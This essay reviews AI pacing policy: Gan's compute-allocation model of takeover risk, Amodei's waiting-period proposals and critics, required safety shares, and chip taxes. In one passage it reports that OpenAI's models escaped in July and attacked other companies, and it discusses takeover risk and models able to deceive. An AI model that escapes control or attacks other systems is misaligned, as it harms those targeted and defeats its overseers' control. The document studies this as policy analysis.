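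Spillovers from safety work to capability make the choice harder. Gan considers a case in which a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of research compute. If the regulator has fixed a plan without knowing this, the spillover does little direct damage, raising the risk from 58.1% to 58.7%. But it also brings better models to customers sooner, which leaves part of the 11.5% allowance unused. A regulator who knew about the spillover could use the rest of the allowance for safety and reduce the risk to about 53%. The spillover in this example is small and safety research is productive, so the result doesn't rule out the earlier case in which a spillover made safety work harmful.

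### Where the numbers come from

These risks are based on estimates and assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25% from a group of forecasters' estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. The split between monthly danger and danger per step is an assumption, as is the rule that half of all learning needs no compute.

Gan also set the speed of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Because Gan assumed that a year is very valuable, the model can't be used as evidence that it is. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumed, taking compute from customers would reduce the danger more than taking it from capability research.

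The assumption that the danger ends after 18 months matters even more. If the monthly danger continued at its final level and declined only as safety knowledge grew, the risk at full speed would be 99.98%, and the steady plan funded by customers would lower it only to 99.25%. Gan also leaves out rivals' reactions, apart from a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

The comparison between the two sources is more robust than the risk figures. When Gan varies the size of the danger and how it is divided up, the threshold stays between 61.8% and 65.3%. It changes much more with the value of an extra unit of service to customers, which is hard to measure.

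### What developers would do with more time

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He had come to this view because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's models had escaped in July and attacked other companies. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

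Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models were too weak then to deceive people or attack computers, so using them to study alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show these problems. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and running the companies more carefully. As in Gan's model, knowledge would have more time to build up before each dangerous step.

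In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who helped invent RLHF and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives another reason to slow development. He thinks that building AI as fast as possible would make an AI takeover about as likely as not, and that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. Donating to safety research doesn't give developers practice at stopping.

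Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. They recommend that governments define in advance when automated AI research becomes too dangerous, and encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest work only after the research passes that point.

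### Fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed that legislation should limit how quickly AI can improve itself. He also rejected a pause, because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits, and because he believes that people can build AI safely. He writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this, it would stop building AI.

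One of his proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer may not use its newest model to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will itself wait 14 days and may lengthen the period later. The company has also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

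Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate 14 days is. After the first essay, Häggström had compared Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe thing is to stop. After the second, Häggström thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

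Some arithmetic supports the complaint. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models follow once AI starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra time Amodei wanted in September.

Even these totals are too high, because the developer keeps doing research with its previous model. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, researchers using the old one do in 14 days what would have taken about 9 days with the new one, so each 14-day wait sets them back about 5 days. Six such waits delay progress by four weeks, or by four to six months if each wait is as long as Amodei recommends.

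Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to begin. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability research. Mowshowitz, replying to the second essay, calls even the standards Anthropic wants its rivals to match "woefully inadequate". He complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't.

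Amodei's best defence is that he wants the longer wait to apply to every frontier developer. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that a company that waits alone loses customers, investors and researchers to rivals that don't. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI slowed down in August, but only after the July attacks.

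### A cap on capability research

A government could instead limit the compute that developers use for capability research. The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* in August, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support developing tools for pacing. According to Gan, the group proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can examine, limits on which models developers may use for research, and a ceiling on each month's risk.

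Dean and Larsen illustrate the effect of such a policy with a developer that cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. Customers get 51%, so most of the freed compute goes to them rather than to safety research. In this example, slowing down improves the subscriber's service, at least until the point when she would otherwise have had a better model.

On Gan's assumptions, cutting the share from 66% to 20% would lengthen an 18-month period to only about 25 months. Research would run at 55% of its former speed for a given amount of total compute, but that total would keep growing. After about ten months, 20% of the developer's compute would equal 66% of what it had at the start. A cap on the share would therefore add much less time than one would expect from the size of the cut, unless the government also limited total compute.

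ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. Slower American progress would leave them less to learn from. The article concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

### Why a model provider may spend too little

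Even without a race, a company may spend too little on safety because other people get much of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, it damages the agencies' reputations.

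The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Suppose an extra $10 million of training by the provider would save the agencies $15 million in accident costs. If the provider recovers only half the saving through higher fees, it gets $7.5 million back and loses $2.5 million. It will probably not fund the training, although the provider and the agencies together would gain $5 million.

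Competition has a different effect on the agencies, which generally invest more in safety than would be best for the whole industry's profits because each can win business by having fewer accidents than its rivals. In the model, a legal minimum level of safety raises safety investment, but a very strict one lowers profits and might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

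Tsoy deals with errors such as toxic answers and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Underinvestment is likely to be worse for those risks, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm take no part in the market.

### Requiring a share

The simplest way to make developers pay is to require each to spend a set share on safety. In a 2024 article that Gan cites, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% of research compute is less than a fifth of that, though compute is only part of a research budget.

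Requiring a share for safety doesn't determine who gives up the compute. Gan's developer, which starts with 50% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety, could reach one third in two ways.

| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take compute from research | 37% | 18% | 45% | Safety learning is 46% faster, and the period ends nearly two months later |
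| Take compute from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | Safety learning is 62% faster, and capability arrives on the original dates |

If a law instead required 25% of all compute for safety, the developer could choose the second row and not slow down. It would have five times as much safety compute as before, and customers would lose about a quarter of the value of their service over the period. To make developers slow down as well, the law would need to cap capability research or protect customers' share.

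Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It covers monitoring, internal controls and outside auditors but, as Gan observes, sets no amount of compute for safety research. A requirement to use a share of compute for safety research would also need compute audits to stop companies from relabelling capability research as safety work.

### Taxing chips

A tax would take the choice of safety projects away from developers. Jones, who estimated how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk, also asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, should fund safety research. If developers spent $100 billion a year on chips, a 5% tax would raise up to $5 billion, nearly three times what outside funders expect to give to safety in 2026. The tax would also make compute more expensive for every developer it covered, so it might slow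 progress a little without putting the most careful developer at a disadvantage.

Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and that the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while other AI laws would need more votes. But the revenue may not go to safety work. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies' stock to start a public wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Either might help the translator who has lost her clients, but neither is designed to reduce the risk of extinction.

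Developers can also avoid a tax by moving their computing to countries that don't charge it. A tax on chips falls on safety research and serving customers as well as on capability research. Exempting safety research would lower its cost, but give companies another reason to relabel other work as safety research.

Gan also cites work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles showing that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about risk. Suppose releasing a model earns a developer 10 and causes expected harm of 12, half of which falls on the developer itself. A tax of 6 equals the expected harm to everyone else. A developer that judges the risk correctly expects to lose 2 and doesn't release the model. One that thinks the risk is a third of its true size counts its own expected harm as 2, so it expects to gain 2 and releases the model.

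A tax of 9 would stop the second developer. But it would also stop the first from releasing a different model that earned 14 and caused the same harm, even though that release would do more good than harm. No single rate gives the right result for both developers, and at the lower rate the developer that underestimates the danger goes ahead. A limit on what anyone may release doesn't depend in this way on what each developer believes, though the government can still misjudge the risk.

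Finally, developers might treat the tax as permission. Once a company has paid for its chips, a chip tax gives it no reason to use them carefully, and its managers may feel that they have already paid for any harm. The households that Harding and Rapson studied used slightly more electricity after joining an offset programme, though that is weak evidence about AI companies. The government could also come to depend on the revenue and hesitate to restrict the industry that provides it. Faivre and Cen recommend that taxes supplement other rules rather than replace them. A government that taxed chips and also capped capability research could state that paying the tax does not entitle a developer to exceed the cap.
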